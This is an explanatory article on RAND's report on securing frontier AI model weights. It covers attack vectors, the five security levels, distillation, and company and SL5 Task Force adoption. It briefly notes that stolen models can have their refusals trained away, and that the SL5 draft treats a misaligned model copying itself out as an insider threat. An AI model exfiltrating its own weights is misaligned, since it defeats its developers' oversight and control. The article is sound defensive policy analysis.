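# RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" Report and Its Five Security Levels

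## What is the report, and why did its authors focus on stolen weights?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, examines how someone could steal a leading AI model's weights, who might try, and what it would take to stop them. The weights are the numbers that hold what the model has learned, and they are its most valuable part. RAND, an American nonprofit that researches public policy and security, describes 38 ways an attacker could get closer to stealing the weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building. The report sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of the attacker each should stop.

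RAND announced the report in its 30 May 2024 newsletter and revised the report in June, adding acknowledgements and a passage in an appendix. An interim report had come out in 2023. Both came from RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats and emerging technologies. Gifts from RAND's supporters funded the final report.

Five of the six authors worked at RAND: Sella Nevo, Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Alexander Bradley and Jeff Alstott. Nevo directed the Meselson Center. The sixth, Dan Lahav, was co-founder and chief executive of the security company Pattern Labs when SecurityWeek interviewed him and Nevo about the report in 2024. Pattern Labs is now called Irregular, and its web page about the report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists Lahav as chief executive. Nevo and Bradley have continued to work on the subject at RAND.

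### Why weights are worth stealing

A language model consists of a mathematical structure, called its architecture, and a very large set of values. Training adjusts these over enormous amounts of text until the model predicts well. RAND uses "weights" to mean all the values learned in training. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time, fill terabytes of storage.

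The argument for guarding model weights starts with how much they cost to produce. RAND cites estimates that OpenAI spent $78 million on training GPT-4 and Google nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. GPT-4's training data was rumoured to exceed ten terabytes. The weights also incorporate researchers' improvements to the training process, so someone who copies them gets the result of all this investment without paying for it.

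Using a stolen model is cheap compared with training one. RAND estimated that the computing costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, GPT-4's training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. (The report converts this to "roughly $0.0065 per word", but its figures give that price per thousand words.) The thief also needs the architecture, but developers find it harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might infer it from the weights. Running a model of this size still takes serious hardware, which is a bigger obstacle for a lone hacker than for a government.

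The developer also can't control a stolen copy. A company that offers its model over the internet can monitor what users ask, close their accounts, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Nevo discussed these protections in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Once a thief runs the model on other machines, the developer can't monitor its use, and the thief can remove the trained refusals with a little further training.

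A developer can't get leaked weights back. RAND counts one case, "and arguably two", in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly. Its sources concern Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Nevo played both down when Rodriguez asked about them. Meta had been giving LLaMA to almost anyone who asked and meant to release it anyway. Mistral had given its model to customers, and an employee of one of them posted it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive responded with a joke about attribution. The two leaks are good evidence that a release is permanent, but they reveal little about what happens when a determined attacker targets a model its developer is trying to protect.

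### Misuse and the lost lead

A theft could lead to two different harms, which call for different amounts of protection. Misuse is the one that recurs throughout the report. Nevo was most worried about biology, where he thought language models were close to giving useful advice on research protocols, though he was unsure whether they would make a decisive difference. He also mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure. He had limited evidence that people would try to use models for harm. Within a month of GPT-4's launch, someone had used it to build an agent called ChaosGPT and given it the goal of destroying humanity, though the agent made little progress.

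Most of this was a forecast. Discussing an early version of the work, Nevo told VentureBeat (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*) that models could plausibly have "significant national security importance" within two years. The case for strong defences in 2024 depended on what later models would be able to do and on how long some of the defences would take to build.

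The other harm is to whoever holds the lead. RAND lists national security and competitiveness among the factors to weigh when choosing a level of protection, but says little more about races between companies or countries. Nevo went further, telling Rodriguez that a theft "might give an attacker years of advantage" over where they would otherwise have been. Others have argued that losing a lead also pressures everyone to hurry. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a developer that is well ahead can slow down when a model looks dangerous, and that stolen weights would take that margin away.

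A stolen model loses competitive value as newer ones overtake it, and a thief who cannot train a successor soon falls behind again. Nevo said that newer models don't remove the risk of misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one. However, the risk of misuse is a reason to guard only models that have a dangerous ability, while the competitive argument applies to every leading model.

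### Why weights, and what the authors left out

RAND's second reason for focusing on weights was that they are easier to guard than the alternatives. A model's architecture is a small amount of information that an engineer can memorize, and many people need to know it to do their jobs. Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from dealers, so they never had sole control of it. Weights differ on each of these points. RAND points out that their size makes copying easier to notice or block, and that most people who work with a model never need to read the full file. They need the model's answers or some measurement of it, which a company can supply through software that does not let the weights out.

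The report focuses on stolen weights partly because that problem is tractable, and the authors are open about what they left out. They do not cover the secrecy of code, data or architecture, sabotage of a model, or what to do after a theft. They also exclude what governments could do and models whose weights nobody considers critical to secure. The authors see no value in guarding particular copies of a model once its developer has published it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since covered one of the omitted topics, the research ideas behind the models.

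### Copying a model without stealing it

A stronger objection to focusing on stolen weights is that a rival may not need them. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model has different weights but many of the same abilities. The report's scope includes "mimicry" of the weights as well as theft, and distillation is one of its 38 attack vectors, the report's term for distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. But RAND had little evidence to draw on, and most of its experts agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain. In 2024, Nevo thought it broadly reasonable to expect a distilled model to be worse than the original, but warned against being too sure.

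By 2026 the US government was treating distillation as a major threat. That September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the advisory, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and used proxy services known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions. Some collected the models' written reasoning as well as their answers. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it has shortened development times and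 lowered training costs.

People disagree about how much of Chinese AI progress distillation explains. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it "part of the reason", a weaker claim than the agencies'. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made similar accusations in April 2026 but argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. The Chinese embassy called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Distillation probably adds to a model that the company has trained for itself, because it yields billions of tokens of answers, while GPT-4's training data, rumoured to be ten terabytes of text, would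 come to a few trillion tokens. A company that distils a model still needs chips, data and skilled staff, much more than a thief with the weights would need.

Even so, distillation weakens the competitive argument for guarding weights. Mahmood testified to the House of Representatives' committee on China in 2026 that distillation is a way to build near-frontier models without costly innovation. If that is right, a company could keep its weights perfectly secure and still lose much of its lead through its own paid service. Distillation weakens the misuse argument less, because a distiller gets only the model's answers, and the developer can train the model to withhold dangerous ones. Outsiders also cannot query an unreleased model, so stealing its weights remains the shortcut to its capabilities.

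There is a more direct attack through the same channel. In model extraction, the attacker tries to work out the weights themselves from the model's answers. Researchers have recovered one layer of OpenAI's models this way through the ordinary paid interface. Whether anyone could recover a whole frontier model is another matter, and the experts' opinions ran from trivial to mathematically impossible. The best argument for "impossible" is that nobody can infer ten trillion bits of weights from a billion bits of answers. Nevo replied by shrinking the target:

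- Models still work reasonably well when engineers keep only 4 of every 16 bits in each weight, which leaves a quarter.
- Many frontier models consist of separate "experts", perhaps eight, and one of them might be enough for a particular purpose. That leaves an eighth of the quarter, or about 300 billion bits.
- ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits a day, so an attacker who was secretly behind a tenth of its traffic would see 300 billion bits in about a month.

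This shows that counting bits cannot settle the question, but it is not a method of attack. A model's answers do not directly reveal its weights, and nobody has shown how to reconstruct the weights from them at this scale.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also raise doubts about the focus on stolen weights. In late 2026 the best of them are some months behind the strongest closed models, so someone who wants a capable model without restrictions can often wait for a comparable open one instead of stealing it. Critics made a similar point from the start. VentureBeat cited researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who saw limited evidence of marginal risk, the danger that open models add to what people can already do with other tools. It also cited technology-policy lawyer Kevin Bankston, who objected to treating weights like munitions.

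RAND answers that the right level of protection depends, among other things, on whether comparable abilities are "already available through other means", and it acknowledges a lively debate about whether some models need securing at all. The report aims to explain how to protect a model once someone has decided that it is worth protecting. This concedes a good deal to the critics, because a model that is only slightly better than a free download does not need defences against foreign intelligence services. The case for protection is still strong for models with a dangerous ability that nobody can get elsewhere, even if the gap will last only months, because defenders can use those months to prepare. Developers and governments have to judge which models those are, and the report gives them no test for doing so.

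### Interviews, scores and a shared language

Much of the evidence about serious attacks is secret, so RAND relied heavily on people who had seen it. It interviewed 32 experts, or 31 by the count in the report's conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four more had previously worked at such companies. Six were government information security specialists, six came from the security industry, and two were experts on insider threats, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals the weights or helps a thief. More than half of the experts therefore worked or had worked for the kind of company whose defences the report examined. They knew the systems best, but they would also have to work under any restrictions. Nevo recalled that some complained in the interviews about limits on how they could work with the weights.

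The authors also reviewed several hundred written sources, including academic papers, government documents and press reports. They then defined five classes of attacking operation by the resources available to each. Next they listed the attack vectors. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully on real systems, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public.

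Experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker. The authors showed them the provisional scores, asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where experts debated the scores in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the report describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. The authors rejected any claim that an attack was infeasible if the record showed that the same class of attacker had already carried it out.

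The scores are therefore informed judgement. Nobody measured how often these attacks succeed, and for the most capable attackers, nobody outside a few agencies could have. RAND reports that many of its national security experts said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so a tally of known incidents would have missed the attacks that the highest levels concern. Asking experts was probably the best method available, but the results reflect the experts' disagreements, which were greater for stronger attackers.

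RAND hoped its report would give companies and policymakers "a shared language" for threats, defences and the results to expect from them. AI companies had begun to publish policies that tied their security to the abilities of their models, starting with Anthropic in September 2023 and OpenAI that December. These policies often said which attackers a model should withstand, but they did not yet say in concrete terms what the company would have to do to achieve this. Officials reading them had no good way to tell what protection they promised. "Securing AI Model Weights" also warns that its lists of measures for each level are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and says security teams should use them to inform their own decisions.

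## How do the five security levels work?

The security levels start from RAND's five classes of attacking operation.

### Five classes of attacking operation

The report ranks these classes by "operational capacity", or OC. Each class includes everything the classes below it can do.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
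| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
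| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades |

The classes describe operations, not the people or countries behind them. A low-priority attack by a capable criminal group counts as OC2. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they give OC5 resources to only a handful of operations. So whether a company is safe from a particular country depends on how badly that country wants the company's weights.

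An insider, such as a senior researcher, usually has less money and hacking skill than a criminal gang but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar level of investment. The defences only partly overlap, so SL3 includes the measures needed against both. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, and RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

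### Thirty-eight attack vectors

The attack vectors fall into nine categories:

- Running unauthorized code (4 vectors) means exploiting software flaws. Some are old flaws that the victim never patched. Others are zero-days, which the vendor and the wider security community do not yet know about or have not yet mitigated.
- Compromising existing credentials (4) includes cracking passwords and deceiving employees, which security specialists call social engineering.
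- Undermining the access control system (4) covers flaws and deliberate backdoors in the system that checks who may enter.
- Bypassing the main security system (3) covers configuration mistakes and less secure copies or entrances.
- AI-specific attacks (5) include flaws in machine-learning software, model extraction and distillation.
- Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) includes eavesdropping and reaching computers that have no outside connection.
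- Unauthorized physical access (7) ranges from planted devices to an armed break-in or a military takeover.
- Supply chain attacks (3) go through the organisation's suppliers or the outside code it uses.
- Human intelligence (5) includes bribery, extortion and getting a trained agent hired.

Only the first four categories, which contain 15 vectors, cover mainstream digital security. The experts mostly agreed about those, but their opinions varied much more on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. A company can't make up for weakness in one category with strength in another, because each may offer a separate route to the weights. For example, excellent defences around the main copy don't protect a forgotten spare copy. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password-manager company, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years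 after a patch came out.

### From scores to levels

In the experts' feasibility scores, a 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 defences. If an attack vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the target had that defence too. They also took into account whether the attacker would go ahead, given the cost and risk.

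An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't steal them. A criminal gang's score of 5 for social engineering does not mean it has a better than 80% chance of stealing a frontier model, because the gang might need to succeed with several vectors in a row, and a leading developer should be a harder target than an average company. But RAND warned that the scores could underestimate the threat, because capable states probably have methods its experts did not know about.

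Each security level matches the operational capacity with the same number. The basic rule is that a defence belongs at the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 for the attack it is meant to stop. Five rows from the score table show how this works:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
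| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Applying the rule to all 38 vectors puts 10 at SL1, 5 at SL2, 14 at SL3, 8 at SL4 and 1 at SL5. (Nine vectors therefore score 1 for every class up to OC3, although the figure in the report's text is eight.) The jump at SL3 is partly due to how the experts scored OC3, which includes both gangs and employees. They based each score on whichever kind of attacker in the class would be best at that attack.

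The rule does little to separate SL5 from SL4, because military takeover is the only attack vector that first appears at SL5. Top-priority operations mostly use the same vectors as ordinary state operations but succeed more often. For example, the score for evading physical access controls rises from 3 to 5, and the score for reaching an isolated network rises from 2 to 4. Most of what distinguishes SL5 therefore had to come from expert judgement.

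RAND also used judgement to adjust the lower levels. Under the rule, defences against planted portable devices should start at SL1, but training staff not to plug in untrusted cables or USB devices starts at SL2. RAND says it settled each level's measures through repeated consultation, considering how they interact and the need for backups when one fails.

A more serious limit is that the rule applies to only one operation at a time. An attack with a 10% chance of success scores 1, which counts as infeasible. But if 20 groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The true figure would be lower, because a company that notices the first attempt may block the rest. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the odds, but the rule doesn't account for them. This matters most for amateur attacks, which are cheap and common.

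### What changes at each level

Each level has a security goal, which names the attackers a system should stop, and a benchmark, which lists the measures that RAND estimated to be the minimum for doing so. The goals are:

- SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts.
- SL2 can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts.
- SL3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats.
- SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions.
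- SL5 has a weaker goal: it should be plausible to claim that the system stops most OC5 operations.

The benchmarks are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also needs everything in SL1 and SL2. They cover training, research, the company's own use of the model, the service it offers to the public, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises.

SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern cloud services sensibly. The company encrypts the weights, requires more than a password to log in, and usually installs updates within two weeks. Its security team may be one person. SL2 is good industry practice applied everywhere. The company keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and employees need a physical security key to access them. It also has outsiders test its defences and keeps qualified people on call at all hours.

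SL3 changes how researchers work, because even authorized people can no longer read the weights directly. The report offers three alternatives:

- Researchers can use approved functions that run or adjust the model without giving away its weights.
- They can run any code they like on a secure server that lets out very little data.
- They can work freely on a computer with no outside connections, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices.

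RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to use the restricted server, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to copy the weights. This would be disruptive. Popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally does not meet the requirement, because it gives users full access to the weights.

An SL3 company also needs an insider threat programme that screens people with access to the weights every six months, requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. The report cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The SL3 security team needs at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who adapted the framework to research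 ideas, also introduce insider controls at their third level.

At SL4 the company builds its most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software. It keeps the weights on physically separate systems and limits how much data their connections can carry. It also uses confidential computing, which protects data during processing, even from the machine's operator. A protected area of the chip generates its own key, uses the key to decrypt the weights, and runs only code that someone has audited and signed. That code can output the model's answers but not its weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, although in 2024 the versions for AI chips were immature and did not protect against physical attacks.

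At SL4, the security team also grows to about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of state-level hacking, and gains the power to veto product decisions. The company vets its investors in case one tries to use its influence to access the weights. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4's storage requirements, though a more specialized service might.

SL5 takes isolation further. The company trains its models and does at least part of its research on a network with no outside connection, and nobody works on the system alone. To serve customers, it would keep the weights in tamperproof devices that can run or fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights. These would resemble the hardware security modules that organisations use to guard cryptographic keys, but RAND knew of no such device for AI models. Security also takes priority over keeping the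 service running, so the service stays down if engineers can repair a fault only by breaking a security rule.

### Independent layers and output limits

RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after all the others had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the whole system fails the test. The higher levels need more layers because states are likely to have many zero-days and may find other unexpected ways in.

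If an attacker had a one in ten chance of beating each layer of security, independently of the others, the chance of beating them all would be 1 in 100 at SL3, 1 in 10,000 at SL4 and 1 in 100 million at SL5. Real layers would rarely protect this well, because they tend to share chips, software or administrators, so one flaw could weaken several at once.

Output limits work because weights are much larger than a model's answers. A thief could copy one terabyte in about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 93 days, which gives the company time to notice.

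RAND suggests much stricter limits. For the restricted server at SL3, it proposes letting out less than 1% of the weights' size per year and gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example. At that rate, one terabyte would take about 285 years. This is not quite consistent with its other example, a quota of 1 gigabyte a month per researcher, under which a single researcher could exceed 1% of a terabyte in a year. At SL4, hardware limits the total across all continuous connections to perhaps 5% of the weights' size a year, so a full copy would take 20 years.

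For a one-terabyte model, 5% is 50 gigabytes, enough for about eight million answers of a thousand words each. A popular service would produce far more than that, so the company would have to spread its customers over many separately protected copies. The experts disagreed sharply about whether output limits work and whether companies could operate under them.

A thief may not need the whole file because, as Nevo pointed out about model extraction, a compressed copy or one part of a model could be useful enough. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size. A tenfold reduction would cut the 20 years at SL4 to two years and the 93 days to about nine days.

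At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes may leave the isolated network each month. Because that still adds up to a terabyte in 20 months, the stronger protection is that several people must review and approve every transfer. The storage devices that carry data out must also be too small to hold more than a hundredth of the weights.

### What RAND recommended in 2024

RAND named eight urgent priorities for frontier AI companies, none of which the industry had fully implemented:

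- Write a security plan that focuses on theft of the weights and considers the full range of threats.
- Keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems with access controls.
- Reduce the number of people authorized to access the weights.
- Harden the interfaces to the model so that nobody can use them to copy the weights out.
- Set up insider threat programmes.
- Build several layers of defence, in case some fail.
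- Hire skilled outside teams to attack the system as real attackers would.
- Use confidential computing to protect the weights while the model is running.

According to the report, companies could do most of this within about a year if they made it a priority. Nearly all of the measures belong at SL3 or below. The exception is confidential computing, an SL4 measure that the report says is harder to implement than the others. The immediate measures were therefore aimed mainly at criminals and insiders, and defences against the strongest states would have to come later.

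RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" in 2024. Off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Companies would need new hardware and probably help from national security agencies. RAND estimated that developing and deploying the critical measures might take about five years, and it was unsure that anyone would do the work without being asked. It recommended starting soon on physical limits to data flow, secure hardware for running models, and isolated networks for training and research.

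RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about reaching SL5 in facilities that only run trained models. It concludes that organisations could build them now using proven technologies, and that the next step is detailed design and prototyping. The facilities would divide the system into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. They would also have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that serves millions of customers over the internet could not easily accept those restrictions, and it still has no demonstrated way to reach SL5.

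## How did the levels become a common reference point?

RAND's report appeared while AI companies were working out what a safety policy should contain. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen of them agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and put the necessary protections in place. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Google DeepMind had announced its policy on 17 May, two weeks before the RAND report came out, in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). By December 2025 twelve companies had published such a policy, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

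The first readers included people well outside those companies. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, the article based on the interview with Nevo and Lahav, presented the levels as useful to any business that runs its own AI. For example, a thief could study a stolen fraud-detection model to learn how to get past it, or an intruder could alter the weights of a model that helps run a factory. The second example goes beyond the RAND report, which left out sabotage. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, recorded an audio version of RAND's short summary, Nevo and colleagues' *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights*, for its series of course readings. The article and the recording made the vocabulary familiar without committing anyone to anything. The levels began to matter more when developers wrote them into their own policies.

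### Company frameworks

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) assigns a security level to each of five dangerous capability thresholds, which the company calls "critical capability levels". A model that reaches one could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections. The company explains its choice of each security level mainly by considering who would want the model and what they could do with it.

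The company recommends "Security Level 2+" for a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model have low to medium resources and probably could not carry out a theft at the level of OC3, RAND's class for criminal gangs and insiders. It recommends the same level for models that greatly assist cyberattacks. It concedes that states might want those models, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, and it does not think higher security would justify the harm to innovation. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI.

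The "2+" is new, and earlier versions recommended plain SL2 for misuse, as a member of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, points out in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The plus stands for extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, such as background checks, a dedicated insider risk team and testers who imitate advanced attackers. RAND put such insiders and groups in OC3, which SL3 should stop, so Google DeepMind has added some protection against them without saying that the system can probably stop them. This is a sensible improvement on SL2, which doesn't cover insiders at all, but it means that one of the scale's most prominent users now relies on an intermediate level that RAND never defined.

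Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, names a RAND level in two places. Anthropic says that security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" would probably be necessary once a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, and again once models can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Both statements stand in a column of recommendations for the whole industry. In the column for its own plans, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current "ASL-3" measures for the first threshold and ambitious security research projects for the second. (ASL-3 comes from Anthropic's own scale of AI Safety Levels and is not the same as RAND's SL3.)

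Because both companies refer to the same scale, an outsider can compare their recommendations:

| Capability | Google DeepMind | Anthropic, for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with limited resources or training to make weapons of mass destruction | Level 2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing rare experts in developing novel chemical or biological weapons | No separate threshold | Roughly SL4 |
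| Greatly assisting cyberattacks | Level 2+ | No separate threshold |
| Manipulating people at large scale | Level 2+ | No separate threshold |
| Speeding up AI progress | Level 3 | Roughly SL4, if the pace doubles |
| Fully automating AI research | Level 4 | Roughly SL4 |

The companies differ less on weapons than "2+" and "SL4" suggest. Anthropic's SL4 recommendation concerns a team with millions of dollars and trained scientists, while Google DeepMind has weaker groups in mind. For weaker groups, Anthropic asks only for precautions against opportunistic theft, which sounds close to SL2. The companies do disagree about a model that doubles the pace of AI progress but cannot yet replace the researchers. Google DeepMind stops at level 3, reasoning that the acceleration would come from whole systems of models and workflows, so a thief who took only the weights would get less.

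Neither company promises to reach SL4 alone. Google DeepMind says that the whole field must adopt its level 4 recommendation, and that its recommended levels have little social value unless everyone applies them. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to add protections while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace. Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level.

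The argument is reasonable when several companies have models of similar strength, because a thief can go to whichever one guards its weights worst. It is much weaker for a company that is clearly ahead, since nobody else has an equivalent model to steal. Anthropic accepts this and says that if it has clear evidence of such a lead in highly capable models, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

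### Goals without benchmarks

Google DeepMind adopts RAND's security goals but not its benchmarks, the lists of concrete measures. It explains this in a footnote, quoting RAND's warning that the benchmarks are not a compliance regime. The choice is reasonable, because RAND's lists date from 2024 and a company with its own data centres and chips may be able to stop the same attackers by other means.

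However, this makes the commitment hard to check. An auditor can count the people on a security team, test whether two layers of defence are independent, or measure how much data can leave a server, but whether a system "can likely thwart" a criminal gang is a judgement. Even a successful theft wouldn't disprove it, because "likely" allows for some failures. Google DeepMind describes level 3 in one sentence, saying it "may include" the level 2+ measures, plus others that prevent people from accessing the weights on their own authority, harden the infrastructure and stop data from leaking out.

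Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company can meet a goal in a slightly different way from the benchmark, but that if it consistently falls short of the benchmark, its security may be inadequate for the class of attacker the goal addresses. A company that adopted the goals could publish how its measures compare with the benchmark and explain the differences. That would keep most of the flexibility and give outsiders a comparison to examine.

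Google DeepMind also allows itself to fall short of the recommended level. It can accept a model's remaining risk if it judges the security adequate for another reason, such as matching what other companies apply to similar models. So an outsider has to ask both what the company means by level 3 and whether it has decided that level 3 is necessary.

This looseness is common. Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting practices that already exist. The study assessed companies' written frameworks, not their behavior, and it predates both of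 the 2026 policies. Its criticism of wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" still applies to Google DeepMind's "may include".

### A route into law

Vague wording matters more now that legislators have started to rely on these frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own, though what counts as a violation is unclear.

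A RAND level could therefore gain some legal force without appearing in a statute, because regulators can enforce a company's promise to meet SL3 once the company writes it into its framework. The same law gives a cautious company a reason to promise less or to word its promises less firmly.

METR (2025) has drafted a model framework that draws on the EU code, SB 53 and wider best practice. Its minimum is security that meets the SL3 goals. This is higher than Google DeepMind's minimum for misuse, which also refers to the goals. The framework is a nonprofit's advice to companies, so it does not show that either law requires SL3.

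### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that started work in March 2025, has begun turning SL5 into requirements that an auditor could check. It has a small core team, about 100 technical participants from AI companies, government and data centre operators, and a separate group of senior executives. Its first draft, version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026.

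The task force wants frontier developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. That fits RAND's 2024 estimate that the critical measures might take about five years. The draft focuses on measures that a company must start early, such as secure buildings, new chip features and a system for vetting staff.

The main intended user is a company close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to get a growing share of a model's value from its own research rather than from selling access. If they are right, SL5 becomes easier to accept, because an isolated network is tolerable for running experiments but poorly suited to serving millions of customers.

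The design begins with a network that may join several sites but has no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the computers that work directly with the most sensitive weights. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data should stop anyone from copying out the weights even if the other defences fail. Other research, including experiments that AI models run, takes place elsewhere on the network.

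Any transfer too large for the data limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices. This would be a serious problem for a company that spreads one training run across several sites, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly. The draft suggests carrying updates between sites once a day, but describes this idea as speculative.

The SL5 controls form an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. The overlay lists only what SL5 adds or changes, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what is left to do. The controls for buildings are based partly on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most closely guarded information.

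The task force's draft also extends SL5 beyond theft of the weights, which was RAND's concern, to cover research secrets, sabotage, and a model's inputs and outputs. It counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, although this version has no measures specific to that case.

Thiergart and colleagues are frank about what they have not solved. They list three open questions with large consequences for the design:

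- Can a private company vet its staff well enough, or does it need the government's help?
- Can anyone reliably detect malicious content hidden in outside data? Today's methods do not stop sophisticated attackers.
- Can encryption protect long-distance links between enclaves against a state?

Current chips also fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attacks. Chip features take years to develop, so companies would have to press suppliers for them now.

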